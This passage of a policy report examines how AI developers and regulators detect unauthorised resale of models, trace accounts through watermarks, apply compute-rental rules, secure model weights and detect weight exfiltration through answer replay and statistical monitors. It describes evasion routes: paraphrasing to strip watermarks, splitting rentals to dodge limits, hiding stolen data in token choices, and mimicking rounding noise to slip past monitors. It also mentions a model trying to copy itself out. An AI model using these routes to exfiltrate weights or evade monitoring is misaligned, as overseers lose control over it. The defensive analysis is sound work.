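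### What a regulator can conclude

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An advertisement for a barred model | Somebody claims to sell it | Whether the seller has it |
| Answers that don't match the model | Customers may be getting something else | Whether the seller also uses the real model, or has altered it |
| Answers that match the model | The seller probably has access to it | Whose account the seller uses, and who its customers are |
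| A match, and the test request in the developer's records | A particular account supplies the seller | Who else is using that account |

An advertisement therefore doesn't prove a leak. If a regulator found 50 websites offering Claude in a barred country, all 50 might be selling a free Chinese model under Claude's name. That would be fraud, but Anthropic's restriction would have held.

A reliable match, by contrast, shows that somebody with authorised access is supplying the seller, unless the seller has a stolen copy of the weights or a very good imitation. The match doesn't have to be complete. A seller that sends only one request in ten to the real model shortchanges its customers but still has access. A seller that recognises test questions and uses the real model only for those also has access. Its answers would mislead a customer checking for substitution but would still reveal the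 leak to a regulator.

Some matches will still be false. In Zhang and colleagues' own trials, LLMmap wrongly accepted 5 per cent of substitutes and wrongly rejected 3 per cent of honest endpoints. If only 10 of 100 sellers had the real model, LLMmap would, at those rates, correctly match nine or ten of them and wrongly match four or five of the other 90, so about a third of the matches would be wrong. A regulator should therefore confirm a match with a different kind of test, or with the developer's records, before treating it as a breach.

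Several sellers may buy from one supplier, so the number of matching sellers can exceed the number of leaks. On MedQA, the three services that Zhang and colleagues audited each agreed with the official Gemini 2.5 Flash on nearly the same share of questions, between 49.57 and 49.65 per cent. A common supplier would explain this, but so would each seller separately turning off the model's reasoning.

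A match also doesn't show that anyone in a barred country is using the model. Wu and colleagues sent all their requests from the United States. To show that barred users can get access, a tester would have to buy it, with permission, from a barred place or as a barred company. Deciding how many such purchases a regulator would need is a sampling problem.

### Tracing the account behind a seller

To find the account a seller is using, a tester could send the seller a request containing an unusual phrase and note the time, and the developer could then search its own records for the phrase. This should be reliable if the seller forwards the text unchanged and somebody has kept it. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS would have to do the search, and an account with zero data retention may have no text to search.

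Sellers sometimes reveal their suppliers by accident. Okta found one whose website displayed a sample answer with an identifier in Google Cloud's format, which suggested that the service ran on that platform. When Okta tested the service, however, none of the answers had such an identifier. Sellers control what they pass on, so they can remove these details or fake them.

The developer could instead watermark the model's answers. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the model's choice of words, and some versions can carry an account number. *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that writes the account number as a string of ones and zeros. Before each word, the method uses a secret key and the preceding words to split the model's vocabulary randomly in two, once for every digit. It then makes the model more likely to choose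 words that fall on the correct side for as many digits as possible. To read the number, the developer uses the key to recreate the splits and takes a majority vote over all the words for each digit.

The mark is easy to damage. With a 32-digit binary number, deleting a tenth of the words left about 71 per cent of the digits correct, and the researchers could almost never recover the whole number. After another AI model paraphrased the text, 51 per cent were correct, hardly better than guessing. *Look It Up* (2026) reports better results, with near-perfect recovery of 24-digit marks from texts of only 127 tokens (words or parts of words) for most of the models tested. Marks of that length can distinguish over 16 million accounts. The paper also reports solid resistance to common attacks.

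A damaged account number can still be useful, because the developer can compare it with every number it has issued. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) describes tracing as checking accounts one by one in this way. Suppose there are a million accounts with random 32-digit binary numbers, and 23 digits of the damaged number are right. About 10,000 accounts would match at least that well by chance, so a single answer can't identify the account. If the tester buys ten such answers and all come from the same account, the combined evidence would almost certainly identify it. But sellers often spread requests over many accounts, so the ten answers may carry ten different numbers.

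A tester who buys answers directly receives them before any customer has edited them, so the mark should be intact unless the seller has rewritten the text. A seller who knew about the marks could rewrite the text with a cheap model, but this would cost some money and reduce the quality somewhat. The developer also has to check that a text contains a mark before reading an account number from it. Gloaguen and colleagues point out that many existing methods produce an account number even from unmarked text, and acting on that number would mean accusing a random customer.

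Anthropic now watermarks Claude's text, but the watermark cannot be used to trace accounts. In August 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* announced a version of SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method, to comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic says the mark contains nothing that identifies a user, organisation or conversation. This protects customers, because if the mark included an account number, anyone who could read it could learn which account had produced, for example, an anonymous complaint. A developer could reduce that risk by adding account numbers only to the answers of accounts it already suspected of resale, but Anthropic has not announced plans to do this.

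The watermark could still help show whether a seller really has Claude. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, it now covers the company's current models, including Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and works on all three big cloud platforms. The detector is in private preview, and those who can apply for access include regulators, law enforcement and independent researchers. A regulator could request several long essays from a seller's endpoint and run them through the detector. Essays would work much better than code or short factual answers, which leave the model little choice of words.

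A mark in every essay would be strong evidence, independent of any fingerprint test, that the seller was using Claude. The detector only estimates how likely it is that Claude was involved, so it couldn't show whether the seller was offering restricted Mythos 5 or a model that anyone in a supported country can buy. A missing mark would be weaker evidence that the seller wasn't using Claude, since the seller might have paraphrased the text. Certain settings on some older models can also make the mark unreliable.

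Even a successful trace identifies only an account. In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) examined five open-source programs that relay requests to models. By default, none of them gave each customer a separate account with the developer. Identifying the customer behind a request would then probably require the seller's records, as it would with an integrator.

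## Customer checks for computing power

People who already have a model's weights don't need an account with a developer or reseller. They may have stolen the weights, downloaded ones that a developer released publicly, or trained a rival model on Claude's answers. But they still need chips to run the model. Chips powerful enough for the largest models are expensive, so many users rent them, and the rental company may be the last one able to refuse them service.

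A compute provider generally knows who is paying and how many chips they use, but not which model the chips are running, so it could hardly enforce a rule such as "nobody may run a stolen copy of Mythos 5". Government rules for compute providers are therefore mostly about who the customer is.

### The 2023 proposal

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government make cloud companies run bank-style checks on their largest AI customers. The checks would apply once a customer's project passed a threshold for the total number of arithmetic operations. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the amount used to train models like GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million. Cloud companies bill for chips by the hour, so they could work out the total from their invoices without looking at the customer's code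 or data.

Above the threshold, the provider would identify and verify the company, its directors and its beneficial owners, much as a bank does. The customer would also explain in general terms what the computing power was for and give details of anyone it was subletting to. The provider would keep records of the customers it had accepted and refused. It would report customers that fitted a high-risk profile to the government, such as those whose source of money was unclear or who sent large amounts of data to a country of concern.

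Egan and Heim preferred this to a ban on renting chips to Chinese companies. A provider can see how much each customer uses and can cut off a rented chip at any time, whereas a chip shipped abroad can't be recalled. They also thought a ban would take business from American cloud companies and push China to develop its own supply.

The proposal covers training new models but not the computing power needed to run existing ones. This seriously limits its use for enforcing access restrictions, because someone who steals a finished model does not need to train it. The threshold would also have needed regular revision. Egan and Heim expected the computing power used for training to double every 6 to 12 months, which would make it 8 to 64 times as large after three years.

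In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a similar rule for infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the business of renting out computing power over a network. American providers would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Commerce had not finalised the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting duty for AI training. The rules Commerce issued in 2026 use export law instead, and attach the customer checks to the sale of the chips.

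### The January 2026 rule on chips for China

On 15 January 2026 the US Commerce Department made it easier to sell China one class of AI chip, which includes Nvidia's H200. Its Bureau of Industry and Security had presumed that it would refuse such sales, but would now judge each application on its merits. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets out the conditions. Several concern remote users, because the buyer may well be a Chinese cloud company that rents out the chips.

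| Subject | What the exporter must supply | What this is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Barred users | Confirmation that the chips are not for military or weapons use, and that no military user or blacklisted company will get remote access | A promise |
| Customer checks | A description of the recipient's know-your-customer procedures | Design |
| Remote users | A list of intended rental customers with links to eight named countries | The recipient's plans |
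| Rented computing | Verification that the recipient and its rental customers will follow limits on passing on models | Mostly a promise |
| Site security | A description of the physical security | Design |
| The chips | A certificate from an independent US laboratory | The chips' actual performance |

The eight countries are Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The list must include customers located in these countries and customers elsewhere whose ultimate parent company is based in one of them. A military contractor from any other country would not appear on it, although the first condition may still bar that contractor from using the chips. The list covers only the customers the recipient intends to serve as of the exporter's application. A cloud company's customers change every week, but the certification includes no schedule for updating the list. Commerce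 could add one as a condition of a particular licence.

The introduction to the rule says the recipient will use "rigorous" customer checks. The certification only requires the exporter to obtain a description of the checks and pass it on, and a description is not evidence that the recipient carries them out.

Two of the conditions concern models. First, a recipient that rents out the chips, and the customers who rent them, must not transfer weights trained on those chips to any user "not previously disclosed on the license or without authorization from BIS" (the export-control agency). This could mean that a transfer needs both disclosure and authorisation, or that either is enough. Second, they must not give a barred user remote access, directly or indirectly, to any algorithm trained on the chips. If a Chinese lab trained a chatbot on rented H200s and offered it to the public, somebody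 would have to keep the Chinese military from signing up. Anthropic has the same problem with Claude, and the rule doesn't explain how a Chinese cloud company should solve it.

Both conditions apply to models trained on the exported chips, so neither covers running a finished model that was trained elsewhere, such as a stolen copy or a free download. Only the general bar on military and blacklisted users would apply in that case. If the user trained the model further on the chips, the resulting weights would probably count as trained there.

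Outside parties are required to check only the hardware. Before export, a US-based laboratory with no financial stake in the deal tests a sample of chips from each shipment to confirm that they are no more powerful than the application states. The laboratory picks the sample itself, which makes it harder for a seller to hide more powerful chips in a shipment. But it does not check customers, or check the chips after they leave the country.

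The agency says it will "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" of the certifications by any method it considers appropriate. It doesn't say how many checks it will make or when. American officials can easily confirm some claims from Washington, such as how many chips a company has sold in the United States. But to find out who is using a data centre in Shanghai, they would need its customer records and probably a visit, which would require the Chinese government's cooperation.

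### Renting chips that a company may not buy

The January rule kept the presumption of refusal for Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. A Chinese firm's office in Singapore, for example, would probably not get a licence to buy H200s, but until November 2026 it could rent any number of them from a nearby data centre.

The gap came from the definition of an export. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the export rules. The chip stays where it is, and the customer receives only the results. This hardly mattered for AI in 2009, but by 2026 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, was citing reports that China might be renting the equivalent of 670,000 Nvidia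 H100 chips. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* calculates that this would increase China's supply of advanced AI computing power by about 60 per cent, which implies that China had the equivalent of roughly 1.1 million H100s without it.

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026. The bill would give the agency clear authority over remote access to controlled goods, but the House and Senate versions differ in which cloud services they cover. The Senate version covers only IaaS, in which a customer rents the machines and installs its own software. IAPS points out that this excludes managed platforms, on which the provider runs the training software and the customer supplies the data. A company barred from IaaS could train the same model on a managed platform. IAPS recommends adding managed platforms to the text.

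The House text appears to go further and include finished software delivered over the internet, which is how most people use Claude or ChatGPT. The government would then have clear power to restrict access to the models themselves. Its June letter to Anthropic used rules written for military-intelligence users, and IAPS considers it unclear whether those rules cover people who use a model without receiving its weights. A broad bill would settle that question, but it could also give the government power over much ordinary business software. If Congress chooses a broad bill, IAPS wants it to set careful limits.

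The bill was still in the Senate in late July. Wiley's alert of 19 November describes the old advisory opinions as the law up to that week, which suggests that Congress had not changed the law by then. Later that month, Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* described growing support in both parties for tighter controls.

A second, narrower bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse of their services to Commerce, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, a Republican, introduced it in the House on 26 June 2026. Gottheimer said it would give companies "the legal clarity they need" to report. The bill might produce useful tips, but it would not require companies to find out who their customers are, and a company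 that chose not to find out would have nothing to report.

### The November 2026 rule

Commerce acted without waiting for either bill. Its new rule, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. The rule leaves the 2009 opinion partly in place and regulates the export of chips. A company now needs a licence to export advanced AI chips, or to pass them on abroad, if it knows that they will go to a data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers data centres whose customers have an ultimate parent based in one of those countries. Under export law, a company also "knows" something if it is aware of a high probability that it is true and chooses to ignore it.

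A data centre that takes on Chinese customers after the chips arrive still needs a licence for the change of use. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. Exporters and data centres must also investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control from the listed countries. This is a wider inquiry than banks make, since they generally ignore small shareholdings.

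"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. The limit applies to a single data centre, or to several networked to work as one, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H200 scores roughly 15,800, so about 760 H200s reach the limit.

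For training, 760 chips is a fairly tight limit. Common estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. An H200 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 760 of them running at 40 per cent of that speed would take about two years. Training a model to compete with today's best would take far more computing power.

The limit is generous for running a copied model. Suppose a stolen model has a trillion weights of one byte each. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so eight could just hold the model, and 16 would leave plenty of room for users' requests. A customer just under the limit could run 47 copies at once without anyone having to apply for a licence. Commerce designed the rule mainly to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models, and it may do that reasonably well, but it gives a developer very little assurance about what happens to weights that have already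 leaked.

### Where the checks fail

**Subletting.** A data centre may rent chips to a reseller that has no Chinese owners but rents them on to a Chinese lab. The November rule covers indirect access, so this arrangement can require a licence, but the data centre's records show only the reseller. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips. A supplier to such a company would have to ask about its customers as well as its owners. Egan and Heim's proposal included that question, but a right to inspect the reseller's accounts would help more, as it would with integrators.

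Banks in the United States must report cash transactions above $10,000, and Egan and Heim describe how customers responded by breaking up large sums. A customer that wanted 5,000 H200s could stay under the limit in the same way, by renting a seventh of them from each of seven unconnected data centres. This would work very well for running a finished model, since each copy can answer requests without contacting the others, but poorly for training a large one, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and the links between sites are slow. Providers would have to compare customer lists to notice the pattern. Egan and Heim recommend that they do, and want the government to explain how to share the lists without breaking competition law.

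**Purpose.** The licence requirement exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what online shops and social networks show people. A Chinese social media company could therefore rent thousands of chips for its recommendations without a licence, and the same chips could train a chatbot. Egan and Heim acknowledge that a provider can struggle to confirm what a customer is doing, and some cloud services deliberately prevent the provider from looking. Egan and Heim suggest monitoring how the customer has connected the chips and how many hours it uses them, which can differ between training a model and running one. Those signs seem much less useful for telling a recommender system from a language model, because companies train both on large clusters. Without hardware that can prove what it is running, the provider has to rely mainly on the customer's word.

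**Providers outside the rule.** Egan and Heim's scheme would have applied to American providers, so a customer could have avoided it by using a foreign one. The November rule reaches foreign data centres through their American chips, but it applies only when there is an export or a transfer abroad. It therefore doesn't cover a chip that Nvidia sells to a data centre in Virginia and that stays there. A Chinese company that rents that chip remotely would apparently still fall under the 2009 opinion, which is one reason the Remote Access Security Act would still matter. Neither approach covers a provider that uses Chinese-made chips.

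Foreign providers that do come under the rule mainly risk losing access to future chips. That should worry a company planning to expand more than one that already has the chips it needs or buys them through smugglers. Commerce has also made it harder to set up such a business by requiring licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American parents are exempt if the exporter files reports.

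A compute provider's customer list is easier to check than an AI developer's because chips can be counted. A data centre with 10,000 chips supplies 240,000 chip-hours a day, and an auditor can compare that total with the hours billed to customers, used in-house and left idle. If 50,000 chip-hours are unaccounted for, someone is using chips without it being recorded. A developer has no comparable total to check its customer list against. The comparison can reveal customers missing from the records, but not those billed under a respectable name that hides who they are.

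### The industry's objections

Cloud companies' most basic complaint about rental controls is that customers will go to foreign competitors while China builds its own supply. Egan and Heim took this seriously, and wanted to restrict only companies on the Entity List, the US government's trade blacklist, until the checks had shown where the risks lay. The November rule is much broader, covering every company based in China that rents above the limit. Its design partly addresses the complaint. Commerce reviews licence applications case by case, and small customers and recommender systems need no licence. The rule also applies to American chips anywhere in the world, so a Chinese customer can't escape it simply by moving from an American cloud company to a Malaysian one.

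Cost is a weaker objection, at least for checks on big customers. Banks and other financial firms in the United States spent an estimated $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022, but banks check millions of people. Few companies rent 760 advanced chips at a time, and those that do have already collected their ownership papers for their own banks. This reasoning would not hold if governments lowered the limit enough to catch people running stolen models, because a limit of 16 chips would cover many start-ups and university departments.

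The official estimates of the burden are little help in judging it. The agency expected its January rule to bring in 100 more licence applications a year and add 28.3 hours of paperwork in total, or about 17 minutes per application. That may be enough to fill in a form, but it can't include the time needed to find out who a Chinese cloud company's customers are.

Egan and Heim respond to the privacy concern by arguing that a provider needs only the customer's identity and the information already on its invoices. This is convincing for a check based on the amount of computing power, but less so for the recommender exemption, because a provider would have to look more closely at the customer's work to confirm its purpose.

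Data centre operators also object to uncertainty about whether their earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal. Morrison Foerster calls some of the government's claims on this "contestable", and an operator that relied on the 2009 opinion could reasonably feel that the rules had changed after it signed its contracts. The 90-day period gives such an operator time to apply for a licence, but it may not get one. Morrison Foerster also advises companies to comment on the limit and on how the rule adds up linked data centres. Both could change, because Commerce is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

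Even a well-designed requirement may achieve little until somebody enforces it. American banks had to report large cash transactions from the early 1970s, but regulators didn't enforce this for more than a decade, and few banks complied. Egan and Heim report that after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, reporting rose sharply, and so did customers' efforts to avoid being reported.

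## Keeping the model weights from being copied

Someone who copies a model's weights can run the model without an account, so customer checks, monitoring and contracts all fail. Only the checks on rented computing power still apply, and they do little to stop anyone from running a trained model.

The loss is also permanent. When Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic could train a new classifier and apply it to every user. It could not have done this for a copy on somebody else's machines. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, reports that at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had already leaked irreversibly, citing leaks from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. A leaked model is also cheap to use, since RAND put the cost of running a frontier model at under half a cent per thousand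 tokens. But a stolen copy loses value as better models come out, so delaying a theft by a year or two can be nearly as good as preventing it.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND interviewed about 30 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights (attack vectors). These include exploiting software flaws, stealing passwords, bribing staff, tampering with a supplier's equipment and, at the extreme, a military takeover of the building. Attackers have already used the vast majority of them against real organisations.

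Strong protection against one kind of attack doesn't make up for weak protection against another. If a company has excellent network security, an attacker can still steal its weights by bribing an employee or taking a copy that a researcher left on a less secure server.

RAND sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and defined a security level (SL) to match each class. It also described a benchmark system for each level. In the table, an independent layer is a defence that should still protect the weights if all the others fail.

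| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what the benchmark adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Encrypted weights kept only on servers, an outside penetration test |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | No direct reading of the weights, even by authorised staff; two independent layers |
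| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

No level guarantees protection. RAND defines SL1 to SL4 as systems that can "likely" stop the attackers each level covers, and SL5 only as one that could "plausibly be claimed" to stop most operations by the attackers it covers.

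The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough to stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, and some insisted on a few dozen at most. RAND's SL3 benchmark allows 100 people to run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies.

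A security level means little unless it covers every copy of the weights, including those on cloud platforms. For weights in the cloud, the SL3 benchmark requires a network dedicated to sensitive data, such as AWS GovCloud instead of standard AWS. RAND doubts that any standard cloud service would qualify for SL4. Amazon runs Claude on its own machines for Bedrock, so Anthropic could not claim SL3 for a model sold there just by securing Anthropic's offices and servers. If AWS still keeps model developers out of the accounts where it runs their models, as it did before Fable 5, they presumably can't inspect the security of their weights there.

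### The draft standard for SL5

In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible". *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of the requirements for reaching it. The draft was written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. Contributors include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, though they don't necessarily endorse all of it. The standard is meant to protect against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge, several years to work, and a budget of up to $1 billion.

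The draft puts every machine that needs the weights inside a "weight enclave" in a single building. Only tested and signed code runs there, on chips that would keep the weights encrypted everywhere except inside the chip. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, and data too large for the link travels on encrypted disks. Researchers work on a wider network around the enclave, which has no connection to the internet. Nobody may enter the secure area alone, and only people with the highest of five internal clearance levels may enter without an escort.

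A company couldn't sell access to a model under these rules, because the network has no publicly accessible parts. The draft is mainly for models a company uses internally, such as those that automate its research. RAND had also made an exception for models in commercial use and called for more research on how to protect them. Nobody has yet written a complete SL5 plan for models like Fable 5, which customers reach over the internet.

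Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without the government's help, or whether any encrypted long-distance link would withstand an attack by a state. They count a model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, but leave specific measures against it to later versions. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 study, has proposed a national effort to reach that level.

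Even perfect protection for the weights doesn't protect the methods used to produce them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that these methods exist in code, documents, conversations and people's memories, so a company can't lock them in one building. But a rival who learns the methods still has to pay for training and doesn't obtain the restricted model itself.

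### What the developers claim

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found measures to protect weights in the published policies of 11 of 12 developers. The exception was the Korean company Naver. A policy is only design evidence, and the three leading American developers make quite different commitments.

| Developer | Stated position | What it leaves open |
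|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Has applied its ASL-3 security standard since May 2025 | The 2025 standard excluded state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, and some insiders |
| Google DeepMind | In 2025, recommended controls roughly equal to SL2, SL3 or SL4, depending on what the model can do | Which level it has reached |
| OpenAI | In 2025, set a "High" security standard and promised to define a stricter "Critical" one | Which attackers the standard should stop |

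Anthropic's claim is the most concrete. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced that the company was applying its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. ASL-3 differs from RAND's similarly named SL3 in how it treats insiders. SL3 is meant to stop a disgruntled employee, whereas the 2025 version of ASL-3 did not cover insiders who could request access to systems that process the weights, a group that could include a large share of Anthropic's technical staff.

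Anthropic has since made its longer-term plans less binding. Its original policy committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that the company substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to *responsible scaling policy v3*, an unofficial summary of the announcement, Anthropic thought it might be unable to meet the higher requirements alone, and cited RAND's view that strong protection against states would need help from the national security community. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the industry.

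No outside body appears to have publicly confirmed that any of these companies has reached a particular level. RAND offers its benchmarks as a guide, not a compliance regime, so it doesn't certify companies either. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, the power to request external reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets rules for selecting reviewers and for the access they get. Such a review may produce good evidence about security, but reading a report is very different from trying to break in. OpenAI promised in 2025 to publish summaries of its security audits, including independent ones.

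### Limits on outgoing data

A thief who steals weights over a network has to move a very large file, so limiting how fast data can leave gives the developer time to notice. Suppose the weights take up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit per second, a good office connection, copying the file out would take about 2.2 hours. At 1 megabit per second, it would take about 93 days. Researchers have studied compressing stolen weights, which would shorten the transfer. An attacker who could shrink the file 16-fold would need less than six days at the slower speed. RAND therefore advises developers to set limits as if the weights were at most a tenth of their actual size.

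RAND's SL4 benchmark is much stricter than a limit of 1 megabit per second. It limits the total data leaving the protected machines over a continuous connection in a year to a small share of the size of the weights, for example 5 per cent. For a 1-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or an average of about 13 kilobits per second. At that rate, copying the full file would take 20 years. The limit has to be in hardware, such as a cable that can't carry more, because an attacker who controls a server can change its software settings.

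Limiting output works much better for a research system than for a popular product. A service that sent its customers 1 terabyte of text a day would use up the year's allowance in 72 minutes. That may explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about output limits. Some thought they would be extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought they would be ineffective and seriously harm legitimate use. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their version depends on the model being much larger than the output that has to leave. They suggest saving capacity by processing answers before they leave the enclave, for instance by removing the model's reasoning, but this couldn't reduce a busy service's traffic several thousandfold. A developer with millions of customers therefore has to check the content of its output as well as the amount.

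### Replaying answers on a trusted server

A server that runs a model must send answers to users, and an attacker who controlled the server could hide stolen data in those answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes to detect this by regenerating a sample of the answers on a separate machine.

The method relies on the way models write. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and then draws one at random. The draws depend on a number called the seed. A second machine with the same model, prompt and seed should therefore choose the same tokens, and an attacker who wants to hide data has to change some of them. The check has four steps:

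1. A gateway between the model and its customers records every prompt and answer, along with the seed and the version of the model and software.
2. An isolated verification server picks some of these exchanges at random, so that nobody on the main server can predict which ones.
3. The verification server runs each prompt and recorded answer through a trusted copy of the model, and works out which token the seed should have produced at each position.
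4. The verification server scores any differences, and security staff investigate those that are too large.

The trusted copy processes the recorded answer in one pass instead of generating a new one. This uses the hardware roughly three to five times as efficiently. It also lets the comparison continue past the first mismatch, because a newly generated answer would diverge from the recorded one after the first different word.

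Even an honest server's output doesn't match the replay perfectly. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the total depends slightly on the order of addition, which changes with the number of requests the server is handling. When two tokens are nearly tied, rounding can change which one the model picks. In the experiments, rounding could have changed the token at only about 2 per cent of positions.

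To allow for this, the method estimates how likely an honest server would have been to choose the recorded token, given normal rounding. It labels the token safe if it is likely enough. It labels an unlikely token suspicious if the model ranked it among its top choices (roughly the top eight in the main results), and dangerous if the model ranked it lower.

Rinberg and colleagues can then calculate the most data that anyone could hide without failing the check. If the check would accept only one token at a position, that position can't carry any hidden data. If it would accept two, the position can carry one bit, and a free choice from a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens could carry about 17 bits. The sum over all positions is an upper limit for any hiding scheme, so the developer doesn't have to guess which one an attacker might use.

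The researchers tested four open models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights, using 500 real user prompts. For the largest model, an attacker who avoided detection could send less than 0.5 per cent of the hidden data possible on an unchecked server. Stealing a 1-terabyte model from a busy service would take more than 200 days instead of about one day. The false-positive rate is unclear because the paper's abstract gives it as 1 per cent and its main text as 0.01 per cent. If the rate is per token, a 500-token answer would contain about five false flags at 1 per cent, but only about one such answer in 20 would contain any at 0.01 per cent.

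The developer needs to replay only a small share of the answers. If a service sends 500 million answers a day and 1 per cent contain hidden data, a random sample of 100,000 answers (0.02 per cent) would include about 1,000 with hidden data.

The guarantee holds only if the verification server is honest, the records are complete and cannot be altered, the sampling is secret, and every outgoing message matches a recorded request. Attackers must also have no other way to get data out, such as signalling through the timing of answers or stealing a disk. These conditions are hardest to meet on someone else's cloud. On Bedrock, AWS runs the model and keeps the text, so AWS would have to do the replay itself or let Anthropic see the records. For customers with zero data retention, the replay would have to happen before the provider deleted the text.

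### Combining weak evidence across answers

Rinberg and colleagues left it to each developer to decide how many flags should trigger an alarm. This choice is difficult for a system that runs continuously. A threshold that produced a false alarm on one honest answer in 1,000 would almost certainly produce at least one in 10,000 answers. A much higher threshold might never detect an attacker who hid only a little data in each answer.

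*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, October 2026) described a way to add up the evidence while limiting false alarms. The developer first collects answers from a server it knows to be honest and measures how they differ from the replay. Counting the answers that differ would be nearly useless, because between 41 and 87 per cent of honest answers, depending on the model, had at least one difference. The monitor therefore also takes into account the margin by which the replay's token outscored the runner-up. Rounding could easily explain a different token when the margin is small, but is an unlikely explanation when it is large.

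The monitor uses seven cut-offs for the size of this margin and keeps a separate score for each. Every score starts at 1, and after each answer the monitor multiplies it by

1 + λ(*A* − *q*)

Here *A* is 1 if the answer contained a difference at or above the cut-off and 0 otherwise, and *q* is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one. The monitor sets λ, which controls how strongly the score reacts, using only earlier answers. If *q* is 0.1 and λ is 5, an answer with such a difference multiplies the score by 5.5, and one without halves it. An honest server produces these differences in at most a tenth of its answers, so the average multiplier is at most 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, and its score doesn't tend to grow however long the monitoring goes on. If a compromised server produced them in half its answers, the score would rise 2.75-fold every two answers.

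The monitor raises the alarm when the average of the seven scores reaches 200. By Ville's inequality, a score that starts at 1 and doesn't grow on average has at most a 0.5 per cent chance of ever reaching 200. There is at most another 0.5 per cent chance that the first measurements underestimated *q*. The total chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 1 per cent, however long the monitor runs, provided conditions stay as they were during calibration.

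The researchers tested the monitor on four open models, using 1,000 simulated streams of 250 answers per setting. When the attacker couldn't see the seed, the monitor caught every attack stream, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and raised no alarms on honest streams. They also tried a simple rule that raises the alarm at the first token Rinberg and colleagues' method would label dangerous. This rule missed the attack completely and raised the alarm on nearly every honest stream. Rinberg and colleagues hadn't proposed the rule, but the result suggests their labels alone would make a poor alarm.

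An attacker who knows the seed can imitate harmless rounding much better. The monitor caught this attacker on two of the models when the hidden data flowed fast enough, but hardly ever on the other two, whose honest answers vary more. The undetected leaks were slow, at a few hundredths of a bit per token. At 0.03 bits per token, a service producing 250 billion tokens a day would take about three years to leak an uncompressed terabyte. A small secret such as a password or an encryption key could leak almost at once, so the monitor protects weights much better than secrets of that size.

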